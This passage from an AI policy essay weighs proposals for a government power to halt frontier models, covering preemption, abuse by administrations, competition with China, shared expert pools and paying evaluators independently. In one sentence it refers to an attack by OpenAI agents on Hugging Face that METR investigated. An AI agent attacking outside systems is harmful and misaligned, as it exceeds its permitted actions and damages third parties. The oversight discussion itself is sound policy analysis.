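Anthropic's record on preemption is mixed. A leaked draft of a bill it had prepared would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), wasn't sure it was better than nothing. A month later Amodei argued that federal rules should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the federal rules shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking regulatory capture would normally want the opposite. A vote on a bill without preemption will test Anthropic's position. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that Altman called regulation "essential" before Congress and was lobbying against a minor safety provision 15 months later.

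### Governments that abuse the power

Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that every revolution in information technology provokes demands for central control. He's right about that, and right to fear that companies would then compete for political favours. People who aren't libertarians also have reason to worry, because the administration that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June was portraying effective altruists as the enemy by September. A broad power to order halts would have given it another way to act against the company.

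This objection supports limiting public power better than it supports leaving the power with companies. A president who abuses a halt right faces judges, legislators and eventually voters, while Amodei and Altman face none of them when they decide what to train. Leicht's *Locked Down* recommends dividing powers over AI security between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. Applied to a halt right, this might mean that one agency could order a two-week stop but would need a court or a bipartisan committee of legislators to approve a longer one. Publishing the reasons for a stop, with secret details removed, would make it harder to disguise a grudge as a safety concern.

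### Losing ground to rivals abroad

If America slowed down alone, Chinese companies would eventually catch up, and the danger would come from their models instead. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* concludes that any practical plan to pace AI development must either throttle Chinese development or include a deal with China. Amodei wants some of both, through export controls on chips, tighter security and talks. Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that a country can regulate how people use AI within its borders much more easily than development at a global frontier.

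Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models on American models' answers and would have less advanced secrets to steal. If China gets half of its progress in these ways, halving the American pace would cut the Chinese pace by about a quarter. The American lead would still shrink, so restraint would buy time but not remove the need for an agreement.

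According to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A two-month delay would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead if China didn't slow down. Legislators can reasonably accept that loss when a model has a known fault and refuse it when the worry is vague. To make that choice well, they need estimates of the lead from someone other than the companies that want to keep it.

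### Depending on the same experts

A new regulator would have to hire people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for AI companies or belong to the community that effective altruism helped build. METR, which investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, is close to that community. If Amodei's embedded evaluators came from such groups, the same people could be advising Congress on the law, testing the models and deciding whether to warn of danger.

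This would still improve on private judgement, since an official could overrule them and a legislature could replace them. But it would weaken the second opinion that a halt right needs. If both teams learned their methods from the same teachers and repeat the same mistakes, the chance that a warning is correct stays at 14 per cent even when the second team repeats it. Regulators could compare the findings of a team of safety researchers with those of a team from aviation or cybersecurity, and publish any disagreements.

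Who pays the evaluators matters as well as where they come from. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

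Congress could do the same by charging AI companies a fee and assigning the evaluators itself. This would also stop Coefficient Giving, or Anthropic's newly rich shareholders, from being the main source of money for the people who inspect Anthropic. But random assignment works best with many qualified teams, and frontier AI has few. A government that wanted independent evaluators in 2030 would have to start paying to train them now.
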